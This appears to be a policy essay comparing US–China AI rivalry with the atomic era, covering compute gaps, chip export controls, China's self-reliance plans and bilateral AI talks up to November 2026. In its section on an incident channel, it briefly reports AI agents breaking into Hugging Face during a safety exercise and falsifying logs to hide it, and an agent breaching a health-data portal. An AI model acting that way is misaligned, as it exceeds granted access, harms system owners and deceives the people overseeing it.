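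Chinese laboratories have come within months of the frontier with far less hardware. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have access to roughly 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad, ChinaTalk reports. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives the same ratio for the two countries as a whole. The Federal Reserve's October 2025 figures for national capacity imply a ratio of only about five to one. The Institute's and the Federal Reserve's figures may differ because the first covers particular laboratories and the second covers national capacity, and because they come from different dates. None of the estimates shows how much of the hardware each country uses to train frontier models.

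The Institute for Progress calculated that a 16-fold advantage in compute should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, roughly half of which Chinese companies recover through distillation. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if each doubling adds equally to the lead, each adds only about three months. On that assumption, Washington could let the ratio fall to eight to one and lose about three months of its lead.

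Fissile material was a much higher barrier than chips are. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope that a uranium bomb needs, and a country had to separate it or make plutonium in reactors before it could build any bomb. A government with half the necessary material could not build one, while a laboratory with half the chips can still train a model, though a weaker one or more slowly. Gordin notes that no country has built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project, which took three and a half years. In AI, later entrants regularly reach the same level of capability with less money and hardware than the first developer, because they can learn from its work.

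Chips are also much easier to share than uranium. A company in Beijing can rent a data centre in another Asian country by the hour and download the finished model. Banks, hospitals and film studios use the same chips, whereas uranium had few industrial uses before the war, so a government that wanted a great deal of it was probably building a bomb.

Even so, China has plenty of good AI researchers but lacks advanced chips, much as the Soviet Union had good physicists but lacked ore and factories. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China's other supposed advantages do not remove this constraint. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but power cannot train a model without the chips and memory to use it. Because chips are physical objects that come from a few manufacturers, a government can count them, stop shipments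 and inspect the buildings that hold them, which it cannot do with an algorithm. Chip supply also determines how widely a country can use a model once it has one.

Export controls on chips resemble Groves's attempt to monopolize uranium, and they can work for a time. Zhipu reportedly postponed its next models after the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting out computing capacity in Asia, according to Tom's Hardware. But Groves's plan depended on the belief that uranium was rare, and it turned out to be fairly plentiful once people had a reason to look for it. Advanced chips are scarce because they are very hard to make, which will protect the American advantage only as long as Chinese manufacturers cannot make comparable ones in large numbers.

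Washington's strongest advantage is in compute, the AI ingredient most like fissile material. An agreement on compute would also cover something inspectors can find. It would settle less than one on uranium, because better software keeps reducing the number of chips needed for a given ability. Any fixed limit would therefore need regular revision.

### Bargaining with a lead of months

Roosevelt could have offered Stalin a part in controlling the atomic bomb, which no other country would have for years. If an American president offered to share the abilities of a current AI model, Chinese developers would expect to have them by the following summer anyway. Washington can still offer to slow its own AI development, but its short lead limits that offer too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom Qian quotes, argues that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead before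 Chinese projects that have not slowed pull ahead. If he is right, Washington could offer to pause alone for some months, but a longer pause would require Beijing to stop too.

A close follower may prefer to catch up before it agrees to anything, as the Soviet Union did with strategic missiles in the 1960s. Beijing could reason that a limit agreed now would leave it permanently in second place, but that if it waited a year or two it could catch up first. That would be an argument for combining targeted dialogue with maximum pressure, as Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, recommends to Trump. The pressure would be meant to convince Beijing that the gap will not close while it waits.

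On these measurements, Beijing has less reason to wait than the phrase "a few months behind" suggests. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 and have never led on Epoch's index. A steady gap of that size means that China is keeping pace but not catching up. AISI found the gap narrowing on cyber tasks in the first half of 2026, but the November scores suggest that it has since widened in general ability. Chinese leaders may not believe American measurements, however, and officials who expect domestic chips to arrive soon could discount them.

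In 1945 the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb, and it could tell itself that the weapon was in safe hands. Near-equals have an added reason to seek limits, because each can expect the other to have any dangerous ability soon after it does, and has to think about living with a rival that has it. 80,000 Hours observes that whatever people fear from the most powerful American AI, they should expect from China about six months later.

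A short lag also makes fair terms easier to write. Suppose the two governments agreed not to build models above a certain level of ability, and American developers reached that level in January 2027. With a lag of seven months, Chinese developers would reach it in August, and the American lead would end. This would be a much better offer to China than Stimson's proposal of September 1945 was to the Soviet Union, which would have been left with no bombs while the United States kept its own. A pause that froze both countries where they stood would repeat Stimson's difficulty on a smaller scale, because China would stay behind.

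The ceiling has two weaknesses. First, both governments would have to agree on when a model had reached it, which could be hard when evaluators' estimates of how far behind DeepSeek V4 Pro is range from two to eight months. Second, the countries would be equal only in the quality of their models. If the compute estimates are even roughly right, American companies could run many times as many copies, and Beijing might want to limit the number of copies too.

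Americans may also put a high value on keeping even a few months of their lead. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, said that the country was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." If AI systems begin to do much of the work of building their successors, a seven-month lead could grow, and the leader would be very reluctant to give it up. The follower would therefore have a reason to want an agreement before then. This version of the early-engagement argument fits a short lead best, but it depends on a forecast at least as uncertain as those of 1945.

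Beijing could sign an agreement while still trying to catch up. China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests that if Chinese leaders doubt they can control the most advanced models, they may put good-enough AI into factories and weapons and try to stop the United States from turning better models into practical advantages. It also suggests that the two countries could take limited steps before they are equal, such as extending their agreement on human control of nuclear weapons to biological threats that AI makes worse. They could agree to that without knowing exactly how large the gap between them is.

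## China's drive for self-reliance compared with the Soviet bomb programme

An early American offer would probably not have stopped Stalin from building his own bomb, and an offer to Beijing may fare no better if Chinese leaders are as determined to have their own AI. They are certainly determined, and they had ambitious AI plans years before Washington restricted their supply of advanced chips. But Stalin wanted a weapon as soon as possible and took whatever help his spies could find. Chinese leaders have turned away foreign chips that would have helped their companies move faster, because they want an AI industry that no foreign government can cut off.

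### What the plans commit the state to

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020 and lead the world in some applications by 2025. It was to become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

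The plan gave three reasons for this goal: other major countries were using AI to strengthen their economies and security, China's economy needed a new source of growth, and its population was ageing. It acknowledged that China lacked high-end chips and major original results in basic theory. Its remedies were fairly open to the outside world. Companies would choose which technologies to pursue and share open-source work, and the state would encourage foreign AI companies and institutes to set up research centres in China.

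The emphasis had changed by April 2025, when the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, held its first study session on AI since 2018. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation of the state media summary, reports that Xi urged his colleagues to "face disparities head-on" and concentrate on mastering high-end chips and basic software. He wanted Chinese AI to run on "autonomously controllable" hardware and software, meaning that no outsider could withhold them. Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, took this as more bad news in China for Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips. In the same speech Xi said AI brought unprecedented risks and called for technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

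In October 2025, the Party's Central Committee set priorities for the next five years. The *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (CSET, 2025) cited growing threats from "hegemonism", the Party's usual word for American power, and urged China to seize the initiative "amid fierce international competition". It also raised concerns about weak demand at home and an ageing population.

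The full five-year plan, adopted in 2026, commits the state to unconventional measures to achieve breakthroughs in chips, basic software and several other technologies. The government is to develop high-performance AI chips, study whether to build very large computing clusters and explore routes to general AI. The plan calls for total spending on research and development to grow by more than 7 per cent a year.

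China's plan is much less focused than Stalin's order of August 1945, which put the atomic bomb ahead of almost everything else. None of the plan's 20 headline indicators sets a target for chips or AI models. Its target for research spending is only a forecast, while its targets for grain, energy production and carbon emissions are binding. AI comes first in a list of eight frontier fields that also includes nuclear fusion and deep-sea exploration. CSET's translator calls the Central Committee's proposal "a long list of often unrelated Party priorities", so the space given to AI is weak evidence of how much Chinese leaders would sacrifice for it, and their conduct over chips is better evidence.

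### The chips that Beijing kept out

The United States introduced export controls on advanced AI chips in 2022 and tightened them over the next two years. In December 2025 Trump partly reversed course by saying Nvidia could sell its H200, an older but still powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming that it would refuse such sales and began considering them case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions: Nvidia could send China no more than half as many chips as it sold to American customers for domestic use, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips bound for China, and Washington collected a 25 per cent tariff.

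Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing let in only a fraction of the chips. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) quotes CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise as saying that China had largely refused delivery even before then.

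Three days later Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as China tried to develop its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But Chinese companies still wanted American hardware. Sen reports in *China's Nvidia H200 Bottleneck Deepens* that an eight-chip H200 server sold in China for about $900,000 in late October, roughly three times the price a year earlier.

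Chinese companies had also ordered about 6 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker chip that American rules allow them to buy. The Standard's *Nvidia China clients to get 1pc of ordered RTX chips* (2026) values those orders at about $70 billion. The companies expected to receive only tens of thousands of the chips in the following four months, because Nvidia could not make them fast enough. They may have ordered more than they needed in the hope of getting a larger share, but demand was plainly strong. H200 orders were few mostly because the Chinese government restricted what companies could import.

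These orders and prices also suggest that Chinese factories were producing far fewer AI chips than the country's companies wanted. American limits on sales of high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment are one reason. Chinese officials still kept out most of the 600,000 chips because they worried about depending on American technology and wanted companies to buy domestic processors. A government that mainly wanted the best possible AI models the next year would have let the chips in.

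Stalin's priorities were almost the reverse of China's, since he copied the American bomb to get his own sooner. Copying did not make him dependent on the United States, because the Americans could not take the design back. An imported chip also keeps working after an embargo, but a company that builds its data centres and software around Nvidia's chips needs a steady supply of new ones. American officials can stop that supply, as they showed in November.

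On 15 November BIS (2026) announced a rule on remote access, the use of chips in someone else's data centre. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). They also need one for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials suspect that buyers divert chips to China.

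The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the threshold is roughly the computing power of 750 H200s. The chips held up in Hong Kong had about 800 times that computing power. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the customer. Chinese companies had been renting American chips abroad under that guidance while their own government kept similar chips out of the country. China's Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures but did not specify them.

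### Did the controls cause the drive?

China's ambitions in AI predate the controls. The government's *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* (2016), translated by CSET, already treated AI as a source of economic growth. The State Council's plan and a more detailed one from the industry ministry followed in 2017. DigiChina's *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* (2017) described a surge of private investment at the same time, so the state was partly following the market. The government had also set up a national investment fund for the domestic chip industry in 2014, with about 139 billion yuan.

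The controls did coincide with a change in how China pursued those ambitions. In 2017 officials saw the shortage of high-end chips as one weakness among several and welcomed foreign companies. By 2025 Xi had made chips a priority and wanted a system that outsiders could not control. The chip fund's third round, in 2024, was worth 344 billion yuan, about two and a half times the first. But the change probably began before 2022, because Washington had already shown Beijing how exposed Chinese companies were when it cut the telecoms company ZTE off from American parts in 2018 and restricted sales to Huawei in 2019.

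If the controls alone had produced the drive for self-reliance, Trump's decision to allow H200 sales should have weakened it. Instead, Beijing restricted imports, which suggests that the drive no longer depends on the controls, whatever started it. This is a rough test, though, because Chinese officials had good reason to think the relaxation might not last. Less than a year after Trump announced it, Nvidia had stopped shipping and Washington had also restricted rented chips. A permanent and believable offer might have had a different effect, though it is hard to see how any American president could make one.

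While lobbying for permission to sell the H200, Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that export controls help Chinese manufacturers. Shay Boloor, a market strategist quoted by Sen, thinks the restrictions could speed up the development of Chinese alternatives by giving domestic suppliers a larger captive market. The mechanism is plausible, although Huang had a commercial interest in the argument and Boloor was making a prediction. It would work whether Washington or Beijing kept American chips out, and Beijing was mostly responsible for keeping out the H200.

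The controls probably hastened China's drive for self-reliance and focused it on chips, but they did not create its wish to lead in AI. Washington therefore cannot expect Beijing to give up its AI programme if the controls are lifted. In 1944 Stalin had not yet committed himself to building a bomb, but any comparable moment for China had passed by July 2017. Anyone proposing talks now has to assume that China will keep developing AI, and ask what it might agree to while doing so.

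### How far the Soviet comparison holds

Chinese leaders share two of Stalin's motives, security and status. The 2017 plan treats AI as a matter of national security and of China's standing as a scientific power. Chinese officials also object to an American monopoly, as Stalin did. AP's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Commerce Ministry accused the United States of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry". Lizzi C. Lee, a policy analyst quoted in the article, thinks each country wants "to make sure the other side cannot establish a tech chokepoint over them."

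Stalin's bomb, however, did nothing for the Soviet economy and used up resources that a ruined country badly needed. Chinese planners expect AI to raise productivity, improve medical care and help the country cope with an ageing population. A general halt to AI development would therefore harm China's economy far more than giving up the bomb would have harmed the Soviet economy in 1944. An agreement limited to particular dangers would be much easier for China to accept, because factories and hospitals do not need a model that can help someone make a pathogen.

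Stalin could assign scientists, factories and prisoners to the bomb as he pleased. China's leading AI developers are companies with customers and investors, and their interests can differ from the government's. They want Nvidia's chips now, while the government wants them to support Chinese suppliers. Advocates of an agreement could take some comfort from this dispute, because the government stopped its largest internet companies from importing hundreds of thousands of chips and so can probably make them obey other limits too. Enforcing a limit on training would still be harder than blocking imports, and Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reported that Beijing had relaxed even the import ban enough for ByteDance and Tencent to take some deliveries.

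Stalin hid his programme even from most of his own government, whereas the Chinese government publishes its AI plans and many Chinese companies release the weights of their best models. American negotiators therefore know much more about China's abilities than Truman knew about Stalin's. They know less about how China's leaders make decisions than about what its AI can do. When the computer scientist Zheng Nanning lectured the Politburo in April 2025, state media did not report what he suggested. News of the limits on H200 imports came largely from unnamed sources. Published plans are partly meant to encourage officials and investors, and would not show what Xi might concede in private.

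The Soviet programme had a clear goal, and once it had produced a bomb, Soviet leaders could negotiate limits as the heads of a nuclear power. China aims to be the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, a goal that depends on what other countries achieve and has no natural end. If Beijing refuses to negotiate until it feels secure, it could wait for a very long time. The most likely turning point is when Chinese factories can make enough competitive AI chips that no American decision could cut off China's supply. But AI also leaves more room for compromise than the bomb did, because China could stop short of developing one dangerous capability and keep the rest of its industry, while an unfinished bomb would have been useless to Stalin.

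### Proposals for cooperation

Beijing has promoted international rules for AI throughout its drive for self-reliance. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at a conference in Shanghai, where the government also published a Global AI Governance Action Plan. The action plan called for testing AI systems for risks, sharing information about threats and preparing for emergencies. These measures overlap with what American advocates of talks want. The five-year plan of 2026 makes setting up the organisation a national goal and also calls for domestic AI chips, so its drafters evidently saw no conflict between international cooperation and self-reliance.

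These proposals also serve China's commercial interests. The five-year plan lists the organisation under its programme for spreading AI through the economy, alongside a cooperation platform for countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas investment scheme. It encourages those countries to develop rules and technical standards together and to build on open-source software. A government could make these proposals to win markets for its technology and still take the risks seriously, but the proposals alone do not show how much it would give up to reduce them.

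In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He also warned that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger" and asked Washington to keep restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, responded on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China.

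Guo was more conciliatory the next day. In Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he said it was important "to promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent [AI] from getting out of control". He pointed to a new edition of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, released the day before. He said no single country or company could solve the problem, and that the United Nations should be the main channel for global governance. The head of the Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks.

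Guo was mainly rejecting a slowdown that would have left China behind and still short of chips. The Soviet Union had objected to the Baruch Plan, and to Johnson's proposed missile freeze in 1964, for much the same reason. Guo did not say how China would respond to equal limits, and nobody in Washington had offered any. Trump had dismissed calls for a slowdown the day before Guo first spoke, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins," so Beijing had little reason to volunteer for restraint.

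The events of November are better evidence that China will negotiate while it builds. The remote-access rule took effect on the day Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen, a few days after China had threatened countermeasures. The two leaders still agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition between the two countries. It was easy for both governments to accept because neither had to build fewer chips or weaker models. It therefore does not show that Beijing would accept a limit on development.

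China's commitment to self-reliance makes some agreements very unlikely. Beijing would almost certainly refuse to limit its chip production or to depend on American data centres, because either would give Washington the hold over Chinese industry that Beijing is trying to escape. Warnings of dangerous incidents, rules for military use and limits on specific AI abilities would not create that dependence, particularly if they applied equally to both countries.

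The drive for self-reliance also gives Washington a reason to make an offer sooner. Access to American chips is one of the most valuable things it can trade, but the Chinese government has already shown that it values this access less than Chinese companies do, and it will value it even less as domestic chips improve. Washington will also lose information as China switches to domestic chips, because American companies and officials can keep at least a rough count of the Nvidia chips that go to China but have no such count of chips made there. An agreement to limit compute would then depend on China letting inspectors into its chip factories, the kind of access that Stalin refused.

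## What US–China talks on AI have produced since 2023

American and Chinese leaders have been discussing AI since November 2023, with one long interruption. These meetings are the closest thing to a direct test of early engagement, because this time Washington approached its rival while the United States was ahead. So far they have produced one published sentence about nuclear weapons and a plan for the two governments to talk regularly and warn each other about AI incidents.

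| Meeting | Main participants | Result on AI | In writing? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Biden, Xi | Decision to hold government talks | Announced publicly | Geneva, six months later |
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | White House and State Department technology officials; Chinese foreign ministry | None | Separate summaries only | Work on the nuclear statement went on |
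| Lima, November 2024 | Biden, Xi | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes | Talks lapsed under Trump |
| Busan, October 2025 | Trump, Xi | None reported | No | A one-year trade truce |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump, Xi | Decision to hold a government dialogue | Confirmed by China's foreign ministry | Talks in New York |
| New York, 20 September 2026 | Bessent, He Lifeng | None announced | One line in a Chinese report | The Washington summit, days later |
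| Washington, September 2026 | Trump, Xi | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | Yes, in two separate texts | Channel still unfinished in November |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Trump, Xi | Humans to be involved in military decisions, by Bessent's account | No | Another meeting due in Miami in December |

### Unofficial dialogues

In a *Track 2 dialogue*, experts from two countries talk without representing their governments. In *Track 1.5* talks, officials also attend. Chinese and American academics, business leaders and civil-society groups have held Track 2 talks on AI. In his essay for Asialink, Jake Sullivan called them valuable but no substitute for contact between governments. Tsinghua CISS, a university security research centre in Beijing, similarly expects scholars and retired officers to use them to build agreement among experts that can eventually help official talks.

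It is hard to tell how often unofficial talks between experts lead to agreements between governments. Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* argues that these "Track 2" talks are often necessary to prepare such agreements, and its main example is China's crackdown on fentanyl factories. But in that case Biden and Xi reached a political agreement first, and the unofficial talks and police cooperation that followed helped carry it out.

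A Track 2 dialogue on the digital economy in October 2025 shows that expert agreement can matter little when leaders are busy with something else. Both delegations recognised that AI poses systemic risks that no country can deal with alone, according to the consensus published by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025), an American non-profit organisation. On the dialogue's last day, Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea. China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists the results of their meeting as a tariff truce and the suspension of trade barriers, including China's export controls on rare earths, with nothing on AI.

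Chinese specialists kept asking for official talks. The newsletter aisafetychina reported that Zhao Hai, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called at Davos in January 2026 for the two governments to revive their dialogue. It also reported that Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February. Neither spoke for the Chinese government, but their appeals show that some well-connected people in Beijing wanted talks before the alarms of that spring.

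### From Woodside to Lima

Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, in November 2023 and decided that their governments should hold formal talks on AI. Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, seemed convinced that the two countries needed an emergency channel for AI, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*. The governments agreed to set up an incident channel almost three years after the meeting.

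The formal talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Two technology officials, Tarun Chhabra from the White House and Seth Center from the State Department, led the American side. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Four people who attended said that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned the conversation to export controls. Both governments called the meeting "constructive", according to *Talks open window for cooperation* (Xu and Yang, 2024) in the state-run China Daily. But they issued separate summaries and agreed on no joint statement, project or rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025)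 describes the outcomes of the whole effort as modest.

The talks failed partly because the two countries sent different kinds of people. The Americans sent technology specialists who wanted to discuss particular dangers, while the Chinese sent diplomats who deal with the United States and for whom, according to the Project Syndicate essay, the talks were mainly about the relationship between the two countries. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) also connects the failure with the make-up of the delegations and recommends that both countries send senior officials together with technical experts. Better delegations would not have removed the dispute over chips, though. Many Chinese experts suspected that the Americans were using talk of AI risk to keep China in second place. They thought the dangers were distant, while the export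 controls were already hurting Chinese companies.

Sullivan said that the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Bohr had expected that an early offer would avoid that suspicion. The Americans approached China early at Geneva but fairly clearly met the same suspicion, because they were restricting China's supply of chips at the time.

American participants disagree about how sincere the Chinese indifference was. Sullivan thinks that Chinese leaders really were less preoccupied with very powerful AI and saw losing control of it as a rather abstract problem. Daniel Remler, who worked on AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts it. He points out that leading Chinese developers follow American work closely and have complained openly of lacking compute, so he thinks China fell behind and focused on practical applications out of necessity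 rather than strategy. He warns that in earlier negotiations Beijing has claimed to be behind in order to win concessions. Sullivan's view implies that talks could go better once Chinese leaders come to share American fears, while Remler's implies that they already understood the danger in 2024 and preferred to bargain over chips.

Six months after Geneva, Biden and Xi met in Lima and stated that humans must keep control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Sullivan has said that this sentence took more than a year to negotiate, so work on it must have begun at about the time of Woodside. One difficulty was that Russia had opposed similar wording in multilateral bodies, so China would be publicly disagreeing with Moscow by accepting it. Sullivan thought the effort was worthwhile because it showed that the two countries could agree on anything about AI.

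The statement is narrower than some descriptions of it, such as the one in *Fears of an AI breakthrough*, which calls it an accord to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. A military could use AI to interpret radar signals or recommend a response and still leave the decision to a person. Tsinghua CISS considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. Neither government said the statement would require it to change what it was doing, and the two leaders provided no way of checking compliance.

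### Eighteen months without progress

Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue but found it uninterested. Even in May 2026, just before Trump went to Beijing, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. Most saw AI as a race only one country could win.

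By then the administration had begun to change its mind. The ability of Anthropic's model Mythos to break into computer systems had alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing. The Carnegie Endowment noted that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found software flaws that experts had missed for decades. Bessent, worried about how exposed large American banks were, met their heads and privately advised that the government should review new models before their release. Before the summit, American and Chinese officials quietly discussed reviving the idea of an emergency channel. A senior American official told reporters that the channel's form was still undecided.

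On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries' shared fear of third parties was easier to discuss than their fear of each other. In a television interview quoted by Semafor, Bessent gave the talks the narrow purpose of finding ways to keep AI models out of the hands of "nonstate actors". South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both governments feared misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs.

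Specialists commenting in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new channels would achieve. Little happened in public for two months. When Reuters reported in July that a dialogue was planned, Chinese commentators suspected that Washington wanted it because China was gaining ground, according to Asia Times (2026). They pointed to the AI partnerships China had just formed with 28 countries.

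### The September agreement

On 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York to prepare for Xi's state visit. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI talks in one sentence at the end of a report on trade. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. The officials also discussed sharing information on risks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

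Trump said AI would be a big topic at the summit, but he did not go in hoping to restrain it. He wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and said China took the same position, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi told Trump that the two countries could exchange views on risks and benefits and jointly prevent misuse. *China, US Can Continue Dialogue on AI to Weigh Risks, Benefits* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that Xi also objected to the "mutual barriers" that had dominated the Geneva talks.

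The two governments then published separate accounts of what they had agreed. The American account is the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), whose wording on AI appears in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists AI seventh.

The two texts match closely on substance. Both provide for a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and commit the governments to set up a communication channel for incidents. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese government expected it "in November 2026". The White House wrote that the countries had "established" the dialogue, while in the Chinese government's English version they "agree on the establishment" of it. These small differences may come from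 translation.

The two governments disagreed more deliberately over the name. Since 2026 the Trump administration has called AI *super intelligence*, or SI, because Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. The White House reported that both leaders had agreed to use the new term and named the talks the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, while Beijing named them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry telling reporters that it "respects the US side's wording", which neither confirms nor denies that the leaders had agreed on the term. Governments that publish different versions of an agreement about a name could also come to disagree over what counts as an incident.

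Neither text defines one. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what would trigger the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

### What the incident channel would need

VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, asked several specialists how the channel could work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, since it can't warn the other about incidents it doesn't know of. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Triolo thought they would also need technical staff, perhaps in their existing AI safety institutes.

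He suggested that one likely trigger would be an AI agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Such breaches had already happened within the West. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide it. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data. If the target had been a Chinese hospital, officials in Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether the breach was an accident or an American attack.

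That case also shows why the channel may be hard to use. A government that reports an accident admits that its companies lost control of a system, and it may have to reveal how the system works to make the warning useful. The other government then has to believe the explanation. Triolo thought the channel could survive a period of tension, depending on how well the two sides protected sensitive information. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks with AI. The channel is better suited to accidents, because a government has no reason to announce its own attack, though it might want to report one by criminals on its territory.

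According to the Chinese account of the September summit, the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". If an AI accident affected weapons or early-warning systems, officers would need that military channel as well, but neither account explains how the two arrangements would work together.

### November 2026

On 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York, Bessent announced that the two countries had begun the dialogue. He expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. They were still setting up the direct channel for incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*, which relays a report in The Hindu, adds that he meant to use the coming Shenzhen meeting to advance the dialogue.

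Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on 19 November, joined on the Chinese side by Wang Yi, He Lifeng and two other senior Party figures, Cai Qi and Huang Kunming. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), the state news agency's Chinese-language report, includes one sentence on AI from Xi's remarks, in which he called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. According to the report, Trump named super intelligence, farm goods and energy as areas for more cooperation. The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The report mentions no rule about military decisions, no session of the AI dialogue and no incident channel.

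The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had reached an agreement on military AI, which he counted among the trip's major achievements, according to The Straits Times. He described the agreement in at least two ways, saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The first rule would require human involvement when a drone chooses a target, or even when a system routes supplies, while the second would let AI do both on its own as long as a person had ordered the campaign.

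Trump told reporters on the same day that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", and later said that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026). Frudd writes for The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Chinese Communist Party. Frudd asked the White House for details but got no answer before publication.

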